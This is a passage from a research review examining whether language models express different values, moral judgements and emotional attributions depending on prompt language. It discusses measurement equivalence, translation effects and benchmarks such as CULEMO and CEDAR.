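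The highest correlations between models and populations were only about 0.4. Most pairs of countries in the study correlated at 0.7 to 0.95, so another country's survey would usually have been a better guide to Danish opinion than a model prompted in Danish. When prompted in Dutch, five of the six models matched American opinion better than Dutch opinion. Three matched American opinion better than Danish opinion when prompted in Danish, but none matched Americans better than Portuguese speakers when prompted in Portuguese. The Portuguese result is encouraging, but it shows only that the models had no particular lean towards the United States when prompted in that language.

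Models that performed better on language tests did not reliably match local opinion better. Among OpenAI's models, greater skill went with a better match in English but a worse one in Dutch. The strongest predictor, with a regression coefficient of 0.62, was consistency, meaning how similar a model's opinions on the same topics were across different wordings. This makes sense statistically, because answers that vary at random cannot correlate strongly with anything. Researchers therefore need to know how much the answers vary within one language before attributing a difference to language.

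### Finding the neutral point in 16 languages

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, measured variation within and between languages in the same experiment. They tested 11 models from five countries on 14 topics, including democracy, gender, immigration and public transport. Instead of asking for opinions, they had the models write short texts and measured how far supposedly neutral texts leaned to one side:

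1. For each combination of model, language and topic, the model writes ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. Each passage has a different prompt. One might ask for a news article about climate change that focuses on mitigation and supports environmental policies.
2. Three other models convert every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
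3. A simple statistical classifier learns to separate the ten passages in favour from the ten against, using only that model's passages on that topic in that language.
4. The classifier scores the ten neutral passages from −1, for text that resembles the case against, to +1, for text that resembles the case in favour. The researchers standardise the scores, combine those from the three embedding models and take the average, which they call the neutral point.

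The experiment produced about 74,000 passages, 30 for each of 2,464 combinations. The researchers don't have to decide what a neutral text about immigration should contain, because each model provides its own two extremes in each language.

Amayuelas and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation came from each part of the design. Systematic variance here means differences linked to the language, topic or model, not differences among the ten neutral passages within one combination of these.

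| Source of variation | Share of systematic variance | Share of all variance |
|---|---|---|
| Language, including its interaction with topic | 62% | 7.4% |
| Topic alone | 26% | 3.1% |
| Model, including all its interactions | 12% | 1.4% |
| Differences among the ten neutral passages | – | 88.0% |

Language therefore mattered about five times as much as the choice of model. But all the systematic differences together made up only 12% of the total variation, so a single passage is poor evidence of how a model writes in any language.

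Most of the language effect came from languages differing in opposite ways on different topics, and hardly any came from a language leaning the same way across topics. On democracy, the neutral passages were closest to the case in favour in Arabic and closest to the case against in Japanese. On public transport, the Chinese passages leaned much further towards the case in favour than the Portuguese ones in all 11 models. It is hard to think of a difference in values that would explain the transport result.

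The models also resembled one another. The average pattern of ten models predicted the eleventh's with a mean correlation of 0.61. Models may learn similar associations from text in the same language. But every model also received the same translated phrases, so an odd phrase in one language could have pushed them all in the same direction.

#### Wording and noise

Amayuelas and colleagues attribute the large variation among neutral passages to the wording of the prompts. To check whether random word choice caused it instead, they ran five models again at temperature 0, which makes a model always choose the most probable next token. The variation within combinations was 86.8% of the total, compared with 87.3% before.

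This rules out most of the randomness in the output, but it does not show that wording explains everything else. Prompt effects shared by all models could account for at most 45.3% of the variation among neutral passages. The features the researchers deliberately varied, such as the type of text and the aspect of the topic, explained just 6.0%. The remainder may include wording effects that differed between models, as well as measurement error, since each classifier learned from only 20 passages. The classifiers' scores for single passages correlated at about 0.34 with human ratings, while two human raters' scores correlated at 0.64. Averages by topic agreed better, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77.

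A more direct comparison used near-synonyms such as "about" and "regarding". After correction for sampling noise, replacing one near-synonym with another in the same language moved the neutral point by 0.163 on the study's scale. Changing the language moved it by 0.284, and changing the model by 0.085. The effect of changing a near-synonym was therefore more than half that of changing the language. The study used only one translation into each language, so it cannot separate the effect of Greek, say, from the effect of these particular Greek phrases.

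#### No match with surveys

Amayuelas and colleagues also tested whether the pattern followed speakers' values. For 11 of the topics, they found related WVS questions and averaged the answers for each language, weighting countries by their number of native speakers. None of the 11 correlations between these averages and the neutral points was significant after correcting for multiple tests. Grouping the languages by similarity did not reproduce familiar cultural regions either. The two most similar pairs were Spanish with Russian and German with Portuguese.

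With 16 languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant even before correction, so the test could easily have missed a moderate link. The neutral point is also an indirect measure of values because it depends on the passages at each end. If the Japanese passages in favour of democratic governance were unusually enthusiastic, ordinary neutral text would look closer to the case against. The study is strong evidence that the language of a prompt affects what models write, but weaker evidence that the effect is unrelated to speakers' values.

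### Moral judgements and Chinese social values

Moral dilemmas allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can ask native speakers to judge the same cases. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One of its four datasets, UniMoral, contains dilemmas and judgements collected separately from speakers of each language. The researchers scored each model by how well its answers matched the majority judgement, using weighted F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1.

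If a model took on the values of each language's speakers, it should match Hindi speakers in Hindi about as well as it matches English speakers in English. But the scores were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Translation cannot explain the gap, since the dilemmas came from native speakers. On a separate set of Chinese dilemmas with Chinese judgements, the models scored highest in Russian, at 0.51, and slightly higher in English than in Chinese.

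These scores don't show that the models applied English speakers' values in Hindi. On a yes-or-no judgement, random guessing would score at least 0.5, so a score of 0.32 suggests that the models had trouble with the task itself. Hindi speakers may also have disagreed more with each other, which would make the majority's answer harder to predict.

Farid and colleagues had another model judge the explanations given by their most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B. Reasoning about consequences was most common in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duties came first. Across the models, native speakers' reported values had few reliable links with the models' choices. How much speakers cared about preventing harm, for example, did not significantly predict those choices in any of the six languages.

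Farid and colleagues also searched the training data of one open model, OLMo-2-32B, for phrases that appeared in its answers. Most of the matching web pages were in the same language as the answer (89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish). They conclude that models draw similar moral ideas from different sources. But a search for exact phrases will mostly find pages in the same language, and only about 3% of the words in the English answers matched. The search is therefore weak evidence of where the moral ideas came from.

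In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on twelve Chinese social values, including harmony, patriotism, freedom and the rule of law. They wrote dilemmas based on topics from the newspaper *People's Daily*. Each dilemma offers one action that upholds a value and another that sacrifices it, often for personal gain. The full set has 14,400 dilemmas in each of six languages. The table shows how strongly four open models endorsed the actions that upheld the values.

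| Model | Support in Chinese | Support in English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 93.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5 | 88.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 88.1 |

Chinese prompts did not noticeably raise support in any model, and in Mistral they lowered it by almost 25 points. Mistral learned mainly from English text, so its low score may reflect poor Chinese more than different values. The form of the question mattered too. When Qwen3-8B had to choose between the two actions instead of rating one, its average support was 62.6 in Chinese and 62.7 in English.

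The study cannot show how closely the models' answers matched the values of Chinese people. The twelve values are the core socialist values that the Chinese government promotes, and the researchers did not compare the answers with a survey of the public. Most people anywhere might also prefer honesty to personal gain, so high support for these values in English is not evidence of Chinese influence.

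Xu and colleagues also measured the models' internal activity. For each value, they took the average activity for actions that upheld it and subtracted the average for actions that sacrificed it. Adding this difference to a model's activity while it answered new questions raised its support for the value. A difference calculated from Chinese text also raised support in the other five languages. This suggests that the models represent these values in partly the same way across languages, which would help explain why translating a question often doesn't bring out different values.

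### People who answer in a second language

People's answers can also depend on the language of the question. In *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014), the psychologist Albert Costa and colleagues presented the footbridge dilemma to people in either their native language or a foreign one. In this dilemma, the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. In the first experiment, 20% of people using their native language would push him, compared with 33% of those using a foreign one. In the second, with Spanish and English speakers, the figures were 18% and 44%. The language made almost no difference when people could save the five by pulling a switch that would kill one person.

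Spanish speakers answering in English and English speakers answering in Spanish both became more willing to push the man. If a language brought out the values of its native speakers, the two groups should have moved in opposite directions. Costa and colleagues argue that a foreign language arouses less emotion, so people feel less horror at the idea of pushing someone. A later meta-analysis, *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi and colleagues, 2021), also found that using a foreign language affects how people respond to moral dilemmas and make choices involving risk.

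Results from questions about values are closer to the popular idea that each language has its own outlook. In a 2005 study, the management researcher Anne-Wil Harzing gave students in 24 countries a questionnaire about values and work, either in English or in their own language. Answers differed less between countries when the questionnaire was in English. The students may have adjusted towards the culture they associated with English, or answered more cautiously in a language they knew less well. An English questionnaire can therefore understate differences between countries, even among human respondents.

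These results should not be used to explain how models behave. A person who learned English at school may have weaker emotional associations with English words than with words from childhood, but nothing comparable has been shown for models. Their weaker performance in Hindi or Arabic may simply come from having less training text in those languages.

### Reading a difference between languages

Models have an advantage over bilingual volunteers because a researcher can ask the same model the same question in both languages any number of times without the first answer influencing the second. If a difference persists over many runs, something about the translated prompt must have caused it. To attribute the difference to the language, the researcher also has to show that it is larger than the differences between several wordings or translations in the same language.

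If a model answers differently in another language, researchers need survey answers from that language's speakers to tell whether the difference reflects their values. The model's answers should move closer to those speakers' answers, and by more than they move towards other populations' answers. Without that second comparison, a prompt that only makes the model more moderate would seem to bring out the values of any country with moderate scores.

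Speakers of some languages don't share a single set of values. Spanish is the main language of Mexico, Spain and other countries, and a question in Spanish gives a model little indication of which country the user lives in. A researcher who wants to know how a model represents Mexicans has to mention Mexico in the prompt. Prompts that don't name a country are still useful for checking whether a result found in English also holds for people who write in Spanish.

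## When does a translated question measure the same thing?

Comparing a model's answers in Spanish with its answers in English, or with Mexicans' answers, makes sense only if the question measures the same thing, on the same scale, in each case. Psychologists call this condition measurement equivalence. A fluent translation doesn't guarantee it. "It is important to her to obey her parents" and "It is important to her to listen to her parents" are both natural sentences, but more people will agree with the second.

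The usual model of an answer, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain for people who test language models, is

score = intercept + loading × trait + error

The trait is what the researcher wants to measure, such as how much someone values conformity. The loading is how many points the answer rises when the trait rises by one. The intercept is the expected answer from a person whose trait is zero. The error covers everything else and averages to zero.

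Suppose people in three countries value conformity equally, at 2 on some scale, and answer a question about it with a number from 1 to 6. Country A uses the original wording. Country B's translation uses a milder verb that almost anyone can accept, which raises the intercept by one point. Country C's translation is partly about good manners, so the answer depends half as much on conformity.

| Country | Intercept | Loading | Average score when the trait is 2 | Average score when the trait is 3 |
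|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

Comparing the averages would make country B look a full point more conformist than country A, although their people have the same values. Country C's average matches country A's only by luck. If some event raised actual conformity by one unit everywhere, countries A and B would both show a rise of one point, because the intercept drops out when the earlier score is subtracted from the later one. Country C would show a rise of half a point, because its loading is half as large. Unequal intercepts are therefore not a problem for an experiment that compares an emotional and a neutral version of a question within each language, as long as answers don't bunch at the end of the scale. But the loadings must be equal before anyone can say that the emotion had a larger effect in one language than in another.

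### Three levels of equivalence

*Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three levels of measurement invariance, each of which includes the one before.

| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which trait | The overall pattern of traits |
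| Metric | Also the loadings | Relations, such as how strongly conformity goes with age |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Averages |

Researchers test for these levels by fitting the equation to all the groups at once, first with each group's own loadings and intercepts, then with equal loadings, and then with equal loadings and intercepts. If a restriction makes the equation fit much worse, the questions don't meet that level of equivalence. Some researchers accept partial equivalence, in which the restriction has to hold for only some questions, at least two per trait.

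The method relies on how answers to several questions about the same trait vary together, so it cannot be used on a single question, such as whether obedience is an important quality in a child. Many comparisons between models and the World Values Survey (WVS) use such questions one at a time.

A questionnaire can fail the test for measurement invariance even among groups that share a language. *Structural relationships between emotional intelligence, well-being, and psychological distress* reports on students in Oman, Kuwait and Jordan, where Arabic is the main language. The loadings were equal across countries but the intercepts were not, so the results can show how emotional intelligence relates to distress in each country, but not which country's students have higher emotional intelligence.

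### Habits of answering

Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that this effect is about 10% in people. It matters for cultural comparison because the habit is stronger in some countries. Strack and Dobewall (2012) analysed answers to Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire from 33 countries in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*. A general tendency to agree accounted for 12% of the variance in Belgium in 2006 and 32% in Turkey in 2008. Every item describes someone who cares about something, so a person who cares about everything gives the same answers as one who agrees out of habit.

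Cultures also differ in how often people choose moderate answers. This habit pulls high averages down and low ones up, so it changes the loadings as well as the intercepts.

People also judge themselves against those around them, which is a less obvious problem. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002), in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, named this the reference-group effect and illustrated it with height. Asked to rate his height from 1 to 7, a man of 175 cm may give a higher number than a man of 180 cm if the average is 173 cm in the first man's country and 183 cm in the second's. Similarly, a Japanese respondent who strongly agrees that she is independent may mean independent for a Japanese person. Such ratings understate the real difference between two countries, and they understate it more when the difference is larger.

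Heine and colleagues found that experts on both cultures agreed that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, but ratings of traits, attitudes and values didn't show this difference. When the researchers changed whom participants compared themselves with, the expected difference grew. People from different cultural backgrounds also differed more when they lived in the same country, and so presumably compared themselves with similar groups, than when they lived in different countries.

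Experts are a risky standard because they can share a stereotype. But *What do cross-national comparisons of personality traits tell us?* reports a similar result using behavioural and demographic signs of conscientiousness instead. These signs matched countries' reputations for conscientiousness but not their people's ratings of themselves.

The preprint *What’s wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* disputes the effect with data on social status. People in rich countries consistently placed themselves higher than people in poor countries did, which shouldn't happen if people compare themselves only with compatriots, so the effect isn't universal. But wealth may be easier to compare across countries than independence, because most people have some idea whether their country is rich, while few know how independent their compatriots are by world standards. Fischer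 and Schwartz found that country explains little of the variance in values, and they ruled out comparison with neighbours as the reason.

### Words without a close equivalent

Some words have no good counterpart in another language. The Spanish *vergüenza* covers both shame and embarrassment. Since embarrassment is common, a question about how often someone feels *vergüenza* will get higher answers than one about shame, which raises the intercept. Chinese has an everyday word, *xiao*, for the respect and care that children owe their parents. English has only "filial piety", which few people would use at home. A translator can write "honouring parents" instead, but that leaves out part of the duty. Languages differ more in how they distinguish specific emotions than in how they separate pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones, so questions about anger or shame are more likely to change meaning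 in translation than questions about feeling good or bad.

### What translators and statisticians can do

In large surveys, two people often translate each question independently. A team then compares the versions, settles the differences and tests the result on respondents. Comparing the versions reveals ambiguities, because two translators seldom resolve an unclear phrase the same way.

Back-translation is an older check. A second person translates the text back into the original language, and the researchers compare the result with the source. *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values* reports that the Russian version of Schwartz's questionnaire was checked this way with native speakers of both languages. Back-translation catches plain errors but can miss differences in scope. If "shame" is translated into Spanish as *vergüenza*, which also covers embarrassment, it may come back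 as "shame", and the researchers would see nothing wrong.

Other remedies adjust the answers. Centring each person's ratings on that person's own average, as Tsai and colleagues did with ratings of feelings, removes the effect of a habit of agreeing with everything. Centring can't correct for one badly translated question, because that question's intercept is off by a different amount from the rest. It also removes any real difference in how much people care about values overall.

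Strack and Dobewall point out another cost, which is that centred ratings tend to correlate negatively because they average zero for each person. The size of this effect is easy to work out. Take k questions that are unrelated and equally variable, centre them, and average one set of a questions and another set of b. The two averages will correlate at

r = −√(ab / ((k − a)(k − b)))

Strack and Dobewall describe an earlier analysis of the 21 questions, in which Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz compared five centred questions with seven others to test whether values of growth conflict with values of self-protection. With those numbers, the formula gives a correlation of −0.40 for unrelated answers. The correlations in European countries ranged from −0.7 to −0.4, so the weakest are about what the formula gives.

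Anchoring vignettes are used to adjust for differences in how people use a rating scale. Respondents rate themselves and a few fictional people. Suppose a vignette describes a woman who turns down a job because her parents object. If people in one country rate her obedience at 5 and people in another rate it at 3, then respondents who give themselves a 4 are less obedient than she is if they live in the first country and more obedient if they live in the second. Weiss and Roberts (2018), in *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality*, adjusted personality scores from Rwanda and the Philippines this way, which made the scores more reliable.

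The adjustment assumes that people rate the character by the same standard they use for themselves, and that everyone sees the same level of the trait in the story. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested both assumptions for mobility and memory in eight African and Asian countries, and neither held between countries. They may be even harder to meet for values, because some readers might see the woman as obedient and others as loving.

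### How Schwartz's questionnaires do

Schwartz's questionnaires have had more of this testing than most. The results below come from Cieciuch and colleagues and the earlier research they review, and they apply to the versions that describe imaginary people.

| Version | Groups compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 items | Countries in the European Social Survey | Only seven separate values; equal loadings, unequal intercepts |
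| 40 items | Poland and Germany | Averages comparable for every value except stimulation |
| 57 items | Eight countries | Equal loadings for all 19 narrower values, equal intercepts for 10 |

When Cieciuch and colleagues let intercepts differ very slightly between countries, rather than requiring them to be equal, all 19 values in the longest version passed. This is encouraging, but the 3,011 participants were mostly women and mostly young or middle-aged, and six of the eight countries were European (the others were Israel and New Zealand). The analysis also left out nine questions that had worked poorly before.

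Evidence from a wider range of places concerns weaker requirements. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch gave a revised questionnaire to 53,472 people in 32 languages. It measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, meaning that the questions about a value got consistent answers within a group. This does not show that intercepts are equal across groups. For the shortest version, the review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* supports comparing averages on three of the four broad groups of values, but not on openness to change.

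Strack and Dobewall found problems even at the lowest level. The contrast between growth and self-protection, one of the circle's two dimensions, accounted for 22% of the variance in Austria in 2002 but only 2% in Turkey in 2008. It accounted for less than 5% in some or all of the samples from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Ukraine. The contrast was weaker in less developed countries, with a correlation of 0.76 between it and economic and social development. It was also weaker in samples with a strong habit of agreement, so the habit may hide some of it. But agreement had no such relation to the circle's other dimension, so it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

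Country may therefore account for more or less of the variance in broad values than the reported 2 to 12%. Unequal intercepts would raise the estimate by adding differences between countries that are unrelated to values, and the reference-group effect would lower it by hiding real differences.

### A model is not a population

Researchers estimate loadings from differences between people. People who give one conformity question a high rating tend to give the others high ratings too, and the strength of this tendency determines the loadings. A thousand answers from one model to one prompt differ only because the program picks tokens at random, so they provide information about the error term but not the loadings.

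One substitute is to have a model play many different people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) audits 37 models used this way, on questionnaires about topics such as work performance and engagement. If questions from two scales correlate with each other almost as strongly as questions within one scale do, the scales aren't measuring separate things. This happened for 33% of pairs of scales in people and for an average of 67% in the models. The simulated respondents were too consistent. Someone described as diligent was also engaged, open to change and good with colleagues.

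The alternative is to treat many models as the population. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that one dimension dominated the differences between the models. If models differ mainly in one way, their answers provide little evidence for distinguishing ten values. Fifty is also a small sample, and models from the same developer are hardly independent.

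With about a hundred models, researchers can check whether questions keep their properties in translation. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) used maths problems in 11 languages and knowledge questions in seven. It estimated each question's difficulty, which is similar to the intercept, and its discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones and corresponds to the loading. For the maths problems, the average correlation between languages was 0.48 for difficulty but only about 0.10 for discrimination. Estimates within one language were stable, so noise isn't the main reason for the low correlations.

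The result may not apply to questions about values, because unlike maths problems they have no right answers. If it does apply, it is a problem for comparing the effect of an emotion across languages, which requires equal loadings above all.

Average scores can't show that a human questionnaire works on a model. Personality questionnaires reverse some statements, so agreeing with "is talkative" raises the score for extraversion and agreeing with "is quiet" lowers it. If half the items are reversed, a model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything scores 4 on half of them and 2 on the rest, for an average of 3. Sühr and colleagues note that human averages also lie near the middle, so this model would look human even though its answers don't depend on the questions. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) concludes that researchers shouldn't compare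 the averages of people and models on a trait until they have shown equal intercepts or the equivalent for ordered answers. By that standard, a model's place on the cultural map summarizes ten answers but doesn't measure its values. Researchers can still ask whether a model gives the same answer to a particular question as most people in a country, because that comparison doesn't assume a hidden trait.

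### Which human habits do models share?

Translation errors affect models as they affect people, since both respond to the wording. It is harder to predict whether models will tend to agree regardless of the question. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that Dorner and colleagues found models agreeing with opposite statements about personality, by up to 1.5 points on the scale. By contrast, Braun asked models 37,975 variations of yes-or-no questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish, and found that they leaned towards "no" in English, according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026). The tasks were very different, so both results may be right. A correction designed for people who say yes too often could make some models' answers worse.

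A model could reproduce the reference-group effect by imitating the self-descriptions in its training text, even though it has no compatriots to compare itself with. For example, a Japanese writer who calls herself independent may mean that she is independent by Japanese standards, and a model that imitates Japanese respondents could describe itself the same way. Nobody seems to have tested whether models do this.

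Scores change with the language of the questionnaire. In *AIPsychoBench* (2025), models scored higher on extraversion in Russian than in English, by an average of 8.2% of the scale. The difference could come from what the models learned from Russian text, or from a few Russian words that are easier to agree with than their English equivalents.

### Small changes in the form of a question

Changes in question format that most people would barely notice can also affect a model's answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions with data from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between the countries, which was 0.114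 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher who listed the options from "very important" down in one language and from "not at all important" up in another could mistake the effect of the order for a cultural difference.

Khan and colleagues also had the models choose between job applicants' cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking for a reason before the rating had the largest effect, 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, on preferences between long-term and short-term orientation.

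Their last experiment tested a report by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. GPT-4o chose the neutral option for every pair of countries when one was available, but its answers ranked the countries when it wasn't. The neutral answers don't prove that the model has no preference, since developers train models to be careful on such topics. But the experiment shows that including or removing a neutral midpoint can lead to opposite conclusions.

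Newer models have the same problem. Nguyen and Ahmad found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered a question about homosexuality differently from its first answer in 25 of 29 other wordings, though usually not by much. They had once replaced "How important is God" with a phrase about the role of God because one model refused the original. The substitute made that question the noisiest of the ten, and restoring the survey's wording lowered its median noise ratio from 1.45 to 0.95. In *Clash of Languages*, swapping one near-synonym for another had more than half as much effect as changing the language.

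A stable answer may still be a poor measure. Four of Nguyen and Ahmad's models rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 every time, but those ratings don't show how the models would advise a user whose son has just come out.

Analysing free text may avoid some of these problems. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that models' answers to standard value questionnaires correlate in ways that contradict Schwartz's theory, but that values inferred from what the models write largely reproduce his circle of values. However, if the method for inferring values relies on a model that has learned the theory, the method itself could produce some of this pattern.

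### Tests made by translation

Most multilingual tests of models start in English. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) audited 51 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. Counting each language in each dataset as one instance, 56% of instances were translated from English, 36% were written in the language itself and 8% were partly adapted.

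The audit also reports that 36% of the languages appear in only one benchmark, but its main text says one dataset and gives the number as 48 of 219, which is 22%. Either way, many languages have only one test, so researchers can't check its results against another. The 160 languages with the least digital text typically have tests of one to three kinds of task, compared with a median of 14 for the ten languages with the most text. Most of these benchmarks test knowledge and skills, so the audit is only indirect evidence about tests of values.

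A translated question also keeps its original setting. A question about the age at which American children start preschool is still about America when it is in Chinese. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2025) therefore varies the language and the country separately, using questions about everyday life. Averaged across eight models, scores on questions about China were 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English, and scores on questions about Indonesia were 15.7 points higher in Indonesian than in English. Scores on questions about Iran were about a point lower in Persian than in English.

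These results differ from those for values, where naming a country in English usually worked better than switching to its language. A fact about Indonesian snacks may appear mainly in Indonesian text, but plenty of English text describes what Indonesians believe.

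## Do models know that one event can call up different emotions in different cultures?

One test item for language models describes a family reuniting after months apart, where the women greet each other with kisses on the cheek. The question is how "you" feel during this greeting. The majority answer was embarrassment among Chinese and Japanese speakers, contentment among English speakers, and happiness among Arabic, Hindi, Spanish and Swahili speakers.

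In such a test, the model receives an event and a clue to the culture, which may be the prompt language, a country label or a persona. It names the emotion that people there would most likely feel, and scores a point if its answer matches the majority's. This scoring is simple, but it gives the model no credit for recognising that people in the same country would disagree with each other.

### One answer for six countries

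In *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) put 400 questions about everyday events to people in Ethiopia, Germany, India, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. At least five native speakers in each country answered each question in their own language, choosing from joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and neutral.

Most people in the United States and the Emirates said they would feel anger if their parents arranged their marriage without consulting them, while most in the other four countries chose neutral. GPT-4 answered anger for all six countries, although each prompt specified which country it lived in. Belay and colleagues print GPT-4's answers to seven questions, and on six of them it gave the same answer for every country. The exception was a question about someone joining a meeting ten minutes late. GPT-4 answered neutral for the United States and anger for the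 other five countries, but most Americans had chosen anger.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the 11 models in the study, calculated from the published scores. All these prompts named the country.

| Country | Prompt in English | Prompt in local language |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 56% | – |
| Mexico | 54% | 53% (Spanish) |
| United Arab Emirates | 49% | 39% (Arabic) |
| Germany | 47% | 43% (German) |
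| Ethiopia | 46% | 32% (Amharic) |
| India | 37% | 33% (Hindi) |

Outside the United States, models were more accurate in English in 35 of the 55 combinations of model and country, more accurate in the local language in 13, and equally accurate in seven. Mexico was the exception, with seven of the 11 models more accurate in Spanish.

The English prompts seem to have done better because they were in English, not because they named the country. Ten of the models also answered without a country label. For the five countries outside the United States, their average accuracy in English was 48% with the label and 49% without. In the local languages, it was 41% with the label and 40% without. Belay and colleagues report much larger gains from naming the country, including 21 points for GPT-4 in Hindi, but their tables show GPT-4 at 40% with the label and 41% without.

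Some models may have struggled with the task in other languages. Ministral-8B scored 6% in Arabic, while random guessing among six options would score about 17%. A score that low suggests the model gave unusable answers, so we can infer little from it about the model's knowledge of the Emirates.

The labels are another difficulty. In Germany, 87% of the majority answers were neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have scored 87%, while the best model scored 72%. In the Emirates, the same program would have scored 58%, well above the models' average. Even if German annotators would feel little about most of these events, it is hard to believe that most would feel nothing about a marriage arranged without their knowledge. They may have found the questions too hypothetical or answered in a hurry.

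### Matching the language without matching its speakers

The cheek-kissing item comes from CEDAR, a benchmark built by Dai, Shen and colleagues (*Tears or Cheers?*, 2026). It has 1,566 scenarios, each in seven languages, for a total of 10,962 items. A picture accompanies 400 of the scenarios. At least five native speakers of each language labelled every scenario with one of 14 emotions, and the researchers then tested whether 17 models chose the majority label. The prompts did not name a country, so language was the only clue to the culture.

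Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average accuracy on the text-only items, at 47%, with scores ranging from 58% in English to 36% in Japanese. Random guessing would score about 7%, so the models identify people's emotions much better than chance, but they are still far from reliable. People agreed with the labels much more closely. When two more native speakers of each language labelled 100 of the text-only items, their agreement with the original labels was between 0.79 and 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

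The labels partly explain the low Japanese score. Japanese annotators chose embarrassment for 326 of the 1,166 text-only scenarios, while English speakers chose it for 166. All 17 models chose embarrassment less often than people did. They also tended to favour activated emotions such as surprise over calmer ones such as contentment. A model with these tendencies will lose the most points where embarrassment is the most common answer, even if it treats every culture alike.

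Dai and colleagues also tested whether instructions in the same language as the scenario bring a model's answers closer to those of the language's speakers. They varied the language of the scenario separately from the language used for the instructions and the list of emotions. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 27B on text-only items.

| Language of scenario and annotators | Instructions in the same language | Instructions in English |
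|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 49% | 49% |
| Hindi | 47% | 50% |
| Swahili | 43% | 51% |
| Chinese | 41% | 46% |
| Arabic | 39% | 48% |
| Japanese | 36% | 43% |

The model did better with English instructions in every language except Spanish, where they made no difference. A second model, Qwen3-VL-8B, showed the same pattern with larger gaps. Dai and colleagues suggest that using the same language throughout may strengthen stereotypes the model has learned about that language's speakers.

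Gemma scored 46% on the Japanese scenarios when the instructions were in Arabic, ten points higher than with Japanese instructions. Arabic instructions are unlikely to have improved the model's knowledge of Japan, so a simpler explanation may be the Japanese wording, perhaps the names of the 14 emotions. Translated lists don't offer quite the same choices. The Spanish list, for example, uses the broader word *vergüenza* for embarrassment. If the annotators chose from the same lists, some of the apparent disagreement between cultures may also come from the wording.

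The benchmark has a gap because of how Dai and colleagues selected its scenarios. They started with about 42,000 candidates, had three language models predict the emotion in each of seven languages, and dropped every scenario for which the predictions were the same in all seven. They chose the final set from the remaining 7,000 or so. This saved a great deal of human labelling, but it removed the cases where people in different cultures disagree about the emotion and the models predict the same one in every language. If the three models had all predicted anger in every language for the arranged marriage, as GPT-4 did for every country, CEDAR would have excluded it.

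### Playing people of many nationalities

Two other studies took their events from ISEAR, the survey in which people recalled a situation for each of seven emotions. In *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, Turdubaeva and Lee (2026) wanted to separate the culture of the person expressing an emotion from that of the person interpreting it. They took 350 accounts from each of 15 countries, all in English, and had six models respond to every account as a person from each of those countries. An answer counted as correct if it matched the emotion for which the writer had recalled the event.

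The writer's country affected GPT-4o's accuracy much more than the persona's country did. Accuracy ranged from 62% on Chinese accounts to 80% on Austrian and Malawian ones, but only from 72% to 75% across personas. Using a persona from the writer's own country did not help on average, as accuracy was 74% both for these matched pairs and for all pairs. The clearest exception was China, where accuracy was 67% with a Chinese persona.

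These results are weak evidence about how well models take another culture's point of view, because no human readers from other countries took part. Suppose an event made a Swiss writer angry but would make most Indians ashamed. A model asked to answer as an Indian would be marked wrong for correctly answering "shame". The prompt also asked what the persona would feel in the situation, not what the writer felt. The models may have scored low on Chinese accounts because they misunderstand Chinese emotions, or because those accounts were less detailed or poorly translated.

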